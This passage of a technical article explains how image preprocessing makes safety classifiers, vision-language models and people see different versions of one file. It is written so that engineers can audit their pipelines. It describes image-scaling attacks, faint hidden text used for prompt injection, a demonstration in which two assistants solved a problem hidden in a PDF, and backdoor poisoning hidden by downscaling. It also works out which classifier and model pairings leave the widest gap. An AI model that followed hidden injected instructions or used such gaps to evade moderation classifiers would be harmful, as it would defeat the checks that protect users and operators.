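# Images that show different things at different sizes or in different software, and how to test whether an AI safety classifier sees what the model sees

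## How one image file becomes several different images

A digital image file is a compressed record from which software rebuilds a picture. Phones, browsers and AI systems each rebuild it in their own way and at their own size, so one file can yield several pictures. A person sees a version drawn to suit a screen, while an AI model receives an array of numbers that other software has computed from the file, usually after shrinking the picture a good deal. Most of the time these versions match in everything that matters. When they don't, a person and a model, or two models inside one product, act on different pictures, and no error message appears.

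An image file commonly has three viewers. The first is a person, who may be the user, a human moderator or a member of the public. The second is the model that performs the task, today often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The third is often a safety classifier, a model that checks images going into or coming out of another model, the guarded model, and decides whether they break a content policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2025) describes a classifier that is itself a small VLM. It takes an image and a written policy, such as a ban on gore, and returns a score for how likely the image is to break that policy. The operator chooses the score above which images are blocked. The classifier can check photographs before a VLM receives them or pictures that an image generator has produced.

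A view is the exact version of an image that one viewer receives after all processing. A view mismatch is a difference between two views of one file that changes what the image appears to show. Two views almost always differ in some pixel values, but a slight blur that leaves a cat recognizable is not a view mismatch.

### From file to tensor

A phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels has about 12 million pixels. Saved as a JPEG, it is stored as the strengths of a set of wave patterns for each small block of the picture, rather than as pixels. A decoder adds the patterns together to recover the colours. Decoders give slightly different results, although in theory they should all give the same one. *SysNoise* (2023) documents these differences in a benchmark of small discrepancies between the systems engineers use to train models and those they use to run them. Some decoding libraries use faster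 arithmetic that produces slightly worse colours. Many hardware decoders also store brightness separately from colour, in a format that needs only 12 bits per pixel, and converting back to red, green and blue values does not quite restore what direct decoding would have given.

To show the decoded photo to a person, the phone scales it to the screen, blends any transparent parts with the background and displays it. To prepare the photo for a model, software uses preprocessing, the steps that turn an image file into the numbers the model receives. Decoding was the first of these steps, and resizing usually comes next.

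Systems resize images to save computation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, from which many current models descend. It cuts an image into small square patches and handles each patch much as a language model handles a word. An image H pixels high and W wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches, while the full phone photo would give 47,628, or 243 times as many. The model also relates every patch to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches, here by a factor of about 59,000.

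Then the picture has to fit the shape that the model expects. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) describes this step for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. CLIP's software resizes the image so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, then keeps only the central square. The images in that study were already square, so the crop removed nothing, and the version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches received a 7-by-7 grid of them. The phone photo would be about 299 pixels wide after resizing, and the crop would remove a quarter of it, an eighth from each end. The user could see a road sign near the end of the photo that the model never received. Other systems avoid this loss by padding, which adds blank pixels around the picture.

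Finally, the software rescales the pixel values to the range used in training and packs them into a tensor, the array of numbers that a model receives in place of the image. For the phone photo at CLIP's size, the tensor holds 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 50,176 pixels. Each of those pixels stands for about 182 pixels of the original.

These choices are specific to each model. Hugging Face's *Image processors*, the documentation for a popular library of models, explains that each pretrained model comes with its own configuration file for size, cropping and scaling. Two models in one system therefore tend to receive different tensors from the same image unless somebody has arranged otherwise. For example, *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) describes a system that finds the object a phrase refers to. The system preprocesses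 each image separately for a detector and a VLM, with different size limits. This mismatch is an unintended result of each model having its own rules, and a safety classifier and the model it guards usually have the same mismatch.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The most common difference is lost detail. The small print on a photographed medicine box may be legible on the user's screen but become a grey smear once the software shrinks the photo. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studied when VLMs trust an image, and three of its models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels. Adding blur and noise to the full-size picture hardly changed how often their answers followed the image, because shrinking it afterwards removed most of the damage. The same levels of blur and noise, added after the shrinking, cut that rate to roughly a third at the strongest setting. Looking at the full-size file would therefore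 have given a wrong impression of what those models received.

Resizing can erase a detail completely. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but differ only in detail that resizing removes. Both images in a pair reached the model as bit-for-bit identical tensors, and the model's output was the same for both images in all 18 pairs scored. A better prompt, longer reasoning or further training cannot help with such a pair, because any method that uses only the tensor will be right exactly half the time. If a share κ of the pairs in a set is affected, accuracy on the whole set cannot exceed 1 − κ/2, so the limit is 95% when a tenth of the pairs are affected. The researchers built these images for the purpose, so the result proves that complete loss is possible but does not estimate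 how often it happens in ordinary photographs.

Shrinking an image can also make something new appear. Some resizing methods calculate each pixel of the result from only a few pixels of the original, and those few may not be typical of the rest. This can accidentally produce aliasing, such as false ripples on a striped shirt in a small picture. It can also be used deliberately to make a different picture appear, which security researchers call an image-scaling attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) includes one file that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at the input size of one well-known image classifier and a boat at the input size of another. *Decamouflage* (2020) gives an example in which a person sees a sheep but the model receives an image of a wolf.

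Two programs can draw the same file differently even at the same size, because they use different parts of its data. Some image formats include an alpha channel, which records how transparent each pixel is. A browser uses it to blend the picture with the page behind. Software that prepares images for a model may drop the alpha channel and keep only the colours, including those of fully transparent pixels, which a person never sees. *Exposing AI Oversights*, the University of Texas at San Antonio's account of its own researchers' work, reports tests of 6,500 images that exploited this difference on 100 AI models, 20 of them commercial cloud services. In one demonstration, ChatGPT mistook an X-ray of a healthy hand for one of a dislocated hand.

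Content can also be too faint for one of the viewers. A person may not see lettering that is nearly the same colour as its background, but the two colours are still different numbers in the tensor. Auth0, a company that makes login software, describes how security testers at the browser maker Brave hid such text in images and how AI browsers read it from screenshots. Here the person and the model may receive the same pixels, but the person can't distinguish the colours on the screen.

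The last kind of pattern is present in every view, but only some viewers recognise it. Hills and trees in a landscape may together form a face, which a person notices on stepping back from the screen, while a model given an adequate copy describes hills and trees. Safety classifiers have similar gaps. The ShieldGemma Team excludes from its classifier's scope images in which a harmless picture and the words printed on it are harmful only in combination. The fault in such cases lies in how the viewer interprets the image, but they are included here because they are hard to distinguish in practice from cases where detail was lost. As Cakiroglu and colleagues point out, a wrong answer looks the same to an observer whether the detail never arrived or the model ignored it. The fixes differ, though, because a sharper copy of the image helps if the detail was lost but wastes computation if the model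 had already received it.

### Accident and intent

Most mismatches are by-products of saving time and memory. *SysNoise* tested more than 20 models without any attack and found that differences between the system used for training and the one used to run the model lowered accuracy by up to 9.97% in image classification and 10.67% in object detection. Those figures cover the whole chain, including arithmetic inside the model, so preprocessing accounts for only part of the loss. Developers have a strong incentive to accept small discrepancies. According to Hugging Face, its default preprocessing software runs up to 33 times faster than the older alternative, which it keeps for older models partly so that users can reproduce the original numbers exactly. Lohn found that a safer resizing method, which averages over many more pixels, stopped the attack he tested but lowered accuracy on ordinary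 images by about two percentage points and could be orders of magnitude slower on large ones.

Deliberate mismatches exploit the same shortcuts. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, stress that image-scaling attacks do not depend on how the model learned, because they act before the image reaches it. A more capable model behind the same resizing step is therefore no better protected. Removing the shortcut deals with both accidental and deliberate mismatches, so an engineer need not know which kind a given mismatch is.

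### Why a mismatch matters

A moderation classifier can pass one picture while the guarded model or the public receives another. Lohn describes how human reviewers can see a harmless image while the machine receives a malicious one, and how people can see restricted content that an automated filter has marked as harmless. The classifier's answer may be correct for the picture it received, so a good benchmark score offers little reassurance against this problem. On its developers' own test set, *ShieldGemma 2* reached F1 scores (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms) between 85.0 and 93.7, depending on the policy. Those scores measure its decisions about the images as it received them, and a separate test is needed to check whether the guarded model receives the same picture.

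The other setting is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user by reading web pages, files or screenshots and then acting on them. An agent may read something its user cannot see. This is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions placed in its material and treats them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put hidden text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. A language model cannot keep commands and data strictly apart, as a database can, because it processes its whole input as one sequence and predicts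 what comes next. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration. Howard's team gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version contained an extra problem that did not appear on the page but that software could extract from the file. Both assistants noticed that the document was odd but solved the extra problem anyway. The file was a PDF whose stored text differed from the drawn page, so the case is similar to the image mismatches above but does not involve an image file. The demonstration used only one quiz, so it cannot establish how often this happens.

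It is hard to establish how often prompt injection attacks succeed in real use. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its list of risks in applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the difference to security teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that few successful ones are publicly recorded. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

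## Listing what each component receives

The search for view mismatches starts with a table that has one row for each component that receives the image. Each row records how software prepares the image for that component. An engineer can fill in much of the table from code and vendors' guides without running a model, and the blanks show where the team most needs to test.

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about customers' photographs. The inventory for this system has six rows, one for each recipient of the photo. An upload service receives the file and stores a copy, often a smaller one. Another program makes a thumbnail for the customer's list of past questions. A safety classifier checks the photo, and the guarded model, here a commercial VLM, answers the question. A human reviewer looks at disputed cases on a web page, and the customer looks at the photo on a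 phone.

| Component | What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload service | Size limit, new file format, compression quality, treatment of transparency | The company's own code |
| Thumbnail | Output size, crop, filter, background colour | The company's code or its image host's settings |
| Safety classifier | Input size and shape, filter, library and version, any extra crops | Configuration file and installed packages for an open model; the vendor for a hosted one |
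| Guarded model | Size rule, detail setting, padding, treatment of colour and transparency | The vendor's guides, in part |
| Human reviewer | Display size, zoom, whether the page loads the original or the thumbnail | The review tool |
| User's screen | Display size, browser or app and its version, page background | Checks on common devices |

The filter in these rows is the resampling filter, the rule for computing each new pixel from old ones when software resizes an image. Nearest-neighbour copies a single old pixel. Bilinear takes a weighted average of nearby pixels, while bicubic and Lanczos use more elaborate weights over a wider neighbourhood. Area averaging takes the mean of all the old pixels that the new one covers. The library is the software package that applies the filter, and its version matters because defaults can change between releases.

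The colour entry should cover conversion to red, green and blue values and what the software puts behind transparent pixels. The list should also include whether the software turns photographs upright. Phones often store a picture sideways with a tag that gives the correct orientation, and a program that ignores the tag passes on a sideways picture.

For size, a rule is more useful than a single number, because many VLMs divide an image into tiles or tokens, and how many depends on the image's dimensions. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) compares pairs of images that differ by only one pixel in height or width but that the models' default software divides into different numbers of tokens or tiles. The rules vary among the open models in *Believing Is Seeing*. Llama-3.2 splits an image into up to four tiles of 560 pixels, Emu3 keeps the total number of pixels within 512 by 512, and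 Idefics2 receives the image at or near full size.

The list should describe the upload service as carefully as the models, because no later component can restore what the service removes. The software for *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a test of whether VLMs detect that an object lacks an essential part, is a typical example. It converts every image to RGB, reduces the longest side to at most 1,600 pixels and saves the result as a JPEG before sending it to a model. The vendor then applies its own resizing rule to that copy.

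### What the vendors of commercial models document

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules exact enough for a developer to calculate the size at which an image reaches the model. Google publishes a budget, but a developer cannot calculate the size from it.

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who ask the Claude models to locate things in images, gives two limits. One is on the length of each side. The other is on visual tokens, the units in which the model processes an image. Each token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image W pixels wide and H pixels high uses

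⌈W/28⌉ × ⌈H/28⌉ tokens,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If an image exceeds either limit, Anthropic's software shrinks it to the largest size that satisfies both and keeps its proportions. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the standard tier allows 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 tokens, and the high-resolution tier allows 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models belong to the high-resolution tier and all others to the standard tier.

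The token limit sets the final size of nearly all photos and screenshots. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels reaches a high-resolution model unchanged. On the standard tier it shrinks to 1,456 by 819, although the edge limit alone would have allowed 1,568 by 882. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the edge limit, but it needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the standard tier reduces it to 924 by 1,307. The software then pads the right and bottom edges to the next multiple of 28, which makes this page 924 by 1,316.

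Anthropic documents other differences between what a user sees and what Claude receives. Claude receives only the first frame of an animation, while the user's browser plays all of them. The programming interface (API) accepts images up to 8,000 pixels on a side, but a stricter limit applies when a request contains more than 20 images, including those the application resends from earlier in the conversation. The API can therefore accept a large image at the start of a conversation and reject it later. Developers can also set the API to reject any image it would otherwise shrink.

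OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer set the level of detail to "low", "high", "original" or "auto", the default. The effect of each setting depends on the model. According to the guide in October 2026, "low" on gpt-6-astra fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels, "high" allows up to 2,500 patches, and "original" keeps the image's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. If the image still needs more than 30,000 patches, the API rejects it. "Auto" works like "original" on this model and on the GPT-5.6 family.

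Older models apply different rules to the same setting names. On gpt-5.5, "original" allows at most 10,000 patches and 6,000 pixels on a side. On gpt-5.4, "auto" works like "high", and "low" can preserve more detail than "high" because it allows 6,144 patches instead of 2,500. The inventory therefore needs the exact model name as well as the setting. If an application never specifies a level of detail, its model can start receiving a much larger picture after a routine upgrade, while its safety classifier still receives the old size.

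Google's *Media resolution* describes the equivalent setting for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models in tokens. An image gets about 280 tokens at "low", 560 at "medium", 1,120 at "high" and 2,240 at "ultra high", and the default is 1,120. Google does not state how many pixels a Gemini token covers, so a developer cannot work out the size of the picture the model receives. Google's open Gemma 4 models use a similar budget, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes tokens that each cover 48 by 48 pixels. At that rate, a square image with a budget of 280 tokens would be about 768 pixels wide, but applying that figure to Gemini would be a guess.

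None of these guides specifies the resampling filter, the library or the treatment of transparent pixels, so an engineer who reproduces Claude's output size exactly may still produce different pixels. The accurate entry for these columns is "not documented", with the date of the check, until the vendor or a test provides the answer. An outsider may be able to fill some of the gaps, because *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) treats a deployed VLM's image pipeline as unknown and shows that the model's answers can partly reveal the settings.

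### What safety classifiers receive

Open classifiers are easier to document because anyone can inspect their files. They usually inherit their input size from the older model they are built on. For a classifier built on CLIP, that size is commonly 224 by 224 pixels, but some CLIP versions take larger images. The VLM LLaVA-1.5 uses a 336-pixel version, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). Listing a classifier as "CLIP-based" is therefore not enough to identify its input size.

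Google built *ShieldGemma 2* on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. NVIDIA used the same base for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which checks a user's prompt, an optional image and an optional response. NVIDIA's model description doesn't give an input size in pixels, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Gemma 3's image encoder takes square images of 896 by 896 pixels. The report also states that when the original image is large or not square, text can become unreadable and small objects can disappear.

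Gemma 3 has an optional feature called Pan & Scan, which cuts an image into equal, non-overlapping crops and resizes each to 896 by 896 pixels. The software uses it only when necessary and limits the number of crops, and the operator can turn it off for speed. Two companies running the same classifier can therefore give it very different amounts of detail. The inventory should record whether Pan & Scan is on, and an engineer should confirm the entry by printing the number and dimensions of the tensors that reach the model.

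The sample code for Nemotron can also give the model two versions of the same image, depending on how the developer supplies it. The code opens a local file and saves it again as a JPEG, but it passes a web address on without that step. A team that tests the classifier on local files and then runs it on web addresses has tested slightly different images from those the classifier will process.

More entries will be blank for hosted classifiers. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free classification service, gives a file limit of 20 MB and lists the categories that apply to images, but it does not give an input size, crop or filter. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so even a measured entry may go out of date. The row should also note that several categories, including hate and harassment, cover only text, and that the service returns a score of 0 for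 them when it receives an image alone. That score means the service did not assess the category, so a system that treats it as a pass will let through a photo of a page of abusive text.

### A worked example with small letters

The effect of these rules is easiest to follow with one image. Take a square picture of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels that contains letters 40 pixels high. A person who zooms in can read them comfortably. When software shrinks the picture, the letters shrink in proportion:

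letter height received = 40 × (output width / 6,000).

The documented rules determine the output width. Claude's standard tier has a budget of 1,568 tokens, which fits 39 × 39 patches (1,521 tokens) but not 40 × 40 (1,600). At 28 pixels per patch, the picture is 39 × 28 = 1,092 pixels wide. The high-resolution tier allows 69 × 69 patches, for a width of 1,932 pixels. OpenAI's budget of 2,500 patches allows 50 × 50, for a width of 1,600 pixels at 32 pixels per patch.

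| Component and setting | Width received (pixels) | Letter height (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based classifier, 224-pixel version | 224 | 1.5 |
| CLIP-based classifier, 336-pixel version | 336 | 2.2 |
| Classifier built on Gemma 3, without Pan & Scan | 896 | 6.0 |
| gpt-6-astra, "low" | 512 | 3.4 |
| gpt-6-astra, "high" | 1,600 | 10.7 |
| gpt-6-astra, "original" or "auto" | Rejected | None |
| gpt-5.5, "original" or "auto" | 3,200 | 21.3 |
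| gpt-5.4, "low" | 2,048 | 13.7 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,092 | 7.3 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,932 | 12.9 |

A capital E shows roughly how legible text is at these heights. It has three horizontal bars with two gaps between them, so it needs at least five rows of pixels to keep the bars apart. At 1.5 pixels, the letter is a smudge in any typeface. At 6 pixels, the bars barely fit, and a slight misalignment with the pixel grid can blur them together, so legibility depends on the typeface, the contrast and the filter. At 11 to 13 pixels, the bars and gaps fit easily.

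If a 224-pixel classifier screens images for a high-resolution Claude model, the model receives about 74 times as many pixels as the classifier and may well read a paragraph that reached the classifier as grey texture. If the paragraph breaks the content policy, the classifier has no basis for blocking it. A stricter threshold would only make the classifier block more pictures with grey texture. With a classifier built on Gemma 3, the model receives only about 4.6 times as many pixels, but the letters are still borderline legible at the classifier's resolution and clearly legible at the model's. If Pan & Scan divided the picture into four, the letters would reach the classifier at about 12 pixels tall, nearly the same height as in the image Claude receives.

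A classifier can also receive more detail than the model it guards, as a Gemma-based classifier does when gpt-6-astra is set to "low". It may then block an image over words the model could not have read, which is a nuisance to the user but a much smaller risk than the reverse.

The rejection in the table gives less protection than it appears to, because a slightly smaller picture is accepted. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses a picture of the rejected size as an example. It needs 188 × 188 = 35,344 patches, which is over the limit of 30,000. A picture of 5,500 by 5,500 pixels needs only 29,584, so at the default setting gpt-6-astra receives it at full size, with letters 40 pixels high. A Gemma-based classifier without Pan & Scan receives the same letters at a height of 6.5 pixels, which is the widest gap for any commercial model in the example.

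An upload service can change all of these figures. If it first reduces the picture to 1,600 pixels, as the software in *MissingBench-Verified* does, the letters are 10.7 pixels high before any vendor's rule applies. A high-resolution Claude model then receives them at that height instead of 12.9, and gpt-6-astra accepts the picture at its default setting. The inventory has to follow the image from the first component, because a calculation based only on the customer's file and the model's guide would have given the wrong answer for both models.

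### Why the library and version matter

Two components with the same output size and the same named filter can still receive different pixels. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank the same photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several libraries and compared the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares two sets of pictures using features that a neural network extracts from them, and identical sets score 0.

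Switching from bicubic to bilinear within Pillow, a common Python image library, gave a distance of 0.64. The bilinear filters of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks, gave distances of 4.36 and 4.34 from the same Pillow bicubic images, so the choice of library mattered far more than the choice between the two filters. Artificial faces from the image generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against real ones when the researchers shrank both with Pillow. By this measure, the artificial faces were closer to real ones than real photographs resized in PyTorch or TensorFlow were to the same photographs resized in Pillow.

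The cause is the width of the filter. Pillow widens its filter as the scale ratio (source width divided by output width) grows, so every source pixel contributes to the result. The PyTorch and TensorFlow functions in the study used a fixed width by default and skipped many pixels, which can produce aliasing. Libraries have changed since 2021 but still differ. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) audited recent versions and found that Pillow widens its filters, as do PyTorch and JAX when their anti-aliasing option is on. Bicubic and Lanczos in OpenCV, another common library, still use a fixed width. Scikit-image blurs the image before resizing it. An entry that reads "bicubic" could refer to any of these methods.

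FID is sensitive, and a difference in features need not change a classifier's decision. *SysNoise* gives a more direct measure by testing classification accuracy. A ResNet-50 image classifier trained on pictures resized with Pillow's bilinear filter labelled 76.6% of test images correctly. Switching to Pillow's bicubic filter made almost no difference, at 76.5%, but OpenCV's bilinear filter reduced accuracy to 75.3%, and nearest-neighbour in either library reduced it to about 72%. Decoding had a smaller effect. A model trained on images decoded by Pillow did equally well with OpenCV's decoder but lost 1.1 percentage points with the decoder in FFmpeg, a video and image tool.

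Larger models mostly lost less when the resizing method changed. A tiny network designed for microcontrollers lost 4.0 points on average, and one of the larger vision transformers lost only 0.2. Today's VLM-based classifiers are much larger than any of these, so their average loss may be small. But an average over ordinary photographs gives little information about an image whose score is close to the blocking threshold, and none about an image designed to exploit the difference.

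Compression has a similar effect. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face images as JPEGs at Pillow's default quality of 75, the distance from the uncompressed images was about 21, although people could hardly see a difference. The effect weakens for larger pictures, so saving as JPEG before shrinking, as NVIDIA's sample code does, should do less damage than doing so afterwards. The order of the steps therefore belongs in the inventory.

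The number of resizing steps also matters. Shocher reduced 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels, once directly and once in five steps, and checked whether a small classifier, ResNet-18, gave both results the same label. The label changed for 2% of crops with Pillow's Lanczos filter, 17% with Pillow's bilinear, 30% with OpenCV's Lanczos and 34% with scikit-image's cubic filter. Random noise of the same overall strength changed the label about as often or more often, so resizing in steps is not unusually harmful for how much it changes the pixels. Shocher measured only whether the labels changed, not which label was correct.

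A product can easily shrink an image two or three times, for example once each in an upload service, a thumbnail program and the model's own software. Each row of the inventory should name the file that component starts from. If the classifier works from the stored copy and the model it guards works from the customer's original, they can receive different pictures even when both rows list "Pillow, bilinear, 896 pixels".

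## How downscaling changes what an image shows

Shrinking an image can add false content or remove real detail, and the balance depends largely on how many original pixels the software uses to compute each new one. Researchers have studied false content since 2017, mostly as a security problem, but exact results on lost detail came only in 2026.

### How a new pixel gets its value

Take one row of grey pixels and shrink it by a scale ratio of r. For each new pixel, the software picks a sample point in the old row, and neighbouring sample points lie r old pixels apart. The new value is a weighted sum of the old pixels around that point:

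d(p) = Σ w(u − g(p)) × s(u),

where s(u) is the value of old pixel u, g(p) is the sample point for new pixel p, and w is the weight that the resampling filter gives to a pixel at that distance. The weights add up to 1. Beyond a certain distance they are all zero, so each filter has a width, k, measured in old pixels. Libraries usually apply the filter along the rows and then along the columns.

If the sample points are further apart than the filter is wide, the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. Quiring and colleagues derived a limit on the share of the source that can matter. For a square picture it is

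share used ≤ (k/r)²,

up to a maximum of 100%. A nearest-neighbour filter is one pixel wide, so it uses 1/r² of the pixels. A bilinear filter with a fixed width of two pixels uses at most 4/r². Area averaging has no gaps, because its width grows with the ratio.

| Filter | Width in old pixels | Share used at ratio 2 | At ratio 4 | At ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 25% | 6.25% | 1% |
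| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | 100% | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Area averaging | r | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are upper limits. For example, when a sample point falls exactly on an original pixel, a fixed bilinear filter uses only that pixel's value. Even a filter that covers every pixel may give almost no weight to pixels at its edges.

When software shrinks a phone photo from 3,024 pixels high to 224 for a CLIP-based classifier, each side shrinks by a factor of 13.5, so each new pixel replaces roughly 182 old ones. A fixed-size bilinear filter computes the new pixel from only four of them. The other 98% of the photo's pixels could change completely without altering the classifier's input.

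A short row shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose eight pixels have the grey values

200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200, 40, 200,

where 0 is black and 255 is white, and software shrinks them to two pixels. The ratio is 4, so each new pixel replaces a group of four.

| Method | New pixels | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, taking the first pixel of each group | 200, 200 | Light grey |
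| Nearest-neighbour, taking the third pixel of each group | 40, 40 | Nearly black |
| Bilinear, fixed width, blending the second and third | 120, 120 | Mid-grey |
| Area averaging | 160, 160 | Slightly darker than most of the row |

Only area averaging gives the true mean brightness. The two nearest-neighbour results differ because libraries use different rules to choose the nearest pixel. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) includes a 6-by-6-pixel image, designed to exaggerate this difference, that nearest-neighbour scaling turns entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. On real photographs, the results usually look alike.

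The dark pixels in the example repeat every four pixels, as do the sample points, so each sample lands on the same part of the pattern. Recording a repeating pattern faithfully requires at least two samples per repeat, a rule called the Nyquist–Shannon theorem. With fewer, the samples also fit a different, coarser pattern. If the dark pixels came every five pixels and the samples every four, the small row would show one dark pixel in every five, which corresponds to a spacing of 20 pixels in the original instead of five. This effect causes the false ripples on a striped shirt, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

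### From accidental ripples to hidden pictures

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker causes aliasing on purpose. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gave the first full demonstration, following an early version that Lohn dates to 2017. The paper tested three frameworks for building neural networks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, with a classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The test image, 672 pixels wide and 224 high, showed a sheep at full size and a wolf after shrinking, even though its width shrank only by a factor of 3 and its height did not change. The default resizing method in all three frameworks produced the wolf. The paper did not establish whether area averaging or Lanczos would also produce it, and warned readers not to assume that those methods were safe.

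They then tried commercial services whose resizing settings were secret. They collected 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and altered each so that resizing should turn it into the same picture of a sheep. Services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident label for every altered image. Microsoft Azure, which returned several kinds of description, included "sheep" in its tags with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the images. Keeping the settings secret gave little protection, because few libraries and filters are in common use and the researchers could infer the likely settings from outside. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began work on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

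Xiao and colleagues named content moderation as a likely target, but all their examples were harmless and they reported no attacks in real use. They wrote that the effect is harder to produce when the image is cropped or blurred before the resize, or when the source image is only slightly larger than the output. A black picture hidden in a white one leaves visible dots.

### Why some libraries resisted

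The 2019 work showed that the attack succeeded but did not fully explain why. Quiring and colleagues traced its success to the gaps between sample points and the unequal weights inside the filter, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) repeats this diagnosis. An attacker can control the small image by changing only the few pixels of the large one that determine it. The smaller the share of pixels changed, the harder the change is to notice. That share falls with the square of the scaling ratio, so large images are the easiest to misuse.

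They read the source code of three libraries to find each filter's width:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2r |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4r |
| Lanczos | 8 | Not offered | 6r |
| Area averaging | r | r | r |

When Pillow shrinks an image with its bilinear filter, it calculates each new pixel from a window of old pixels twice as wide as the gap between sample points. Neighbouring windows overlap, so each old pixel affects more than one new pixel. Editing the original to change one part of the small image therefore also changes the parts next to it.

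To test the analysis, the researchers altered 600 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with 120 in each of five ranges of scale ratio from 2 to 10. They measured separately whether VGG19, a standard image classifier, recognised the hidden picture after the image was shrunk, and whether 36 human participants noticed it at full size.

VGG19 recognised the hidden picture at least 87% of the time with every library, and its rate was lowest with Pillow's bilinear filter. The participants' answers differed far more between libraries. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants noticed nothing once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters, they noticed the hidden picture every time. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, which has the same narrow filter as the other libraries, gave no such protection.

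Area averaging gave a similar result. Two attacks designed specifically for it controlled what the small picture showed in every case. But they largely overwrote the original, so parts of the hidden picture were visible in all the altered files. One attack had to change around half the pixels in most images, and at least 28% in every image.

With a wide filter, an attacker can still choose what the small picture shows, but must put that content into the large picture too, where other viewers can find it. This helps only if some other viewer receives a faithful copy. A reviewer who opens the original will probably notice something wrong, but a safety classifier that uses its own narrow filter may not, even if the guarded model's software uses the best filter available. The researchers recommended area averaging where its blurring does no harm, and they also designed filters that rebuild the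 pixels an attacker would have changed.

### Training data that looks clean

The same weakness can affect a model during training. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) examined what happens when people check training images at full size but the model learns from downscaled copies. They studied backdoors, in which someone adds a mark to some training images and gives them a false label, so that the model later assigns that label to any image with the mark.

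The experiment trained a small classifier on 40,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of images measuring 32 by 32 pixels. The pictures were first enlarged to 256 by 256 to imitate real photographs, which are larger than the model's input. Shrinking them back to 32 by 32 gave a scaling ratio of 8, at which TensorFlow's bilinear filter used at most 6.25% of the pixels. The attacker's mark was a black square in one corner. When 5% of the training images contained it, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to nearly every test image with the square, while its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

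Hiding the square so that it appeared only after shrinking did not change these rates. At full size, a faint patch of noise remained in the corner, which a quick check could easily miss. Quiring and Rieck also tested a method that leaves the labels correct and blends a weak copy of one picture into many others. When they hid the blend the same way, even close inspection did not reveal it, and the method worked almost as well as before. Two early detectors that compared the image before and after resizing missed the hidden squares because the change was too small relative to the whole picture.

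The experiment used a simple model, enlarged pictures and a high share of altered data, so its success rates cannot be used to predict results for a modern VLM. But any team that labels photographs at full size and trains a safety classifier on copies shrunk with a narrow filter has the same gap in its checking procedure, because it has not checked the pictures the classifier learns from.

### One file, two classifiers

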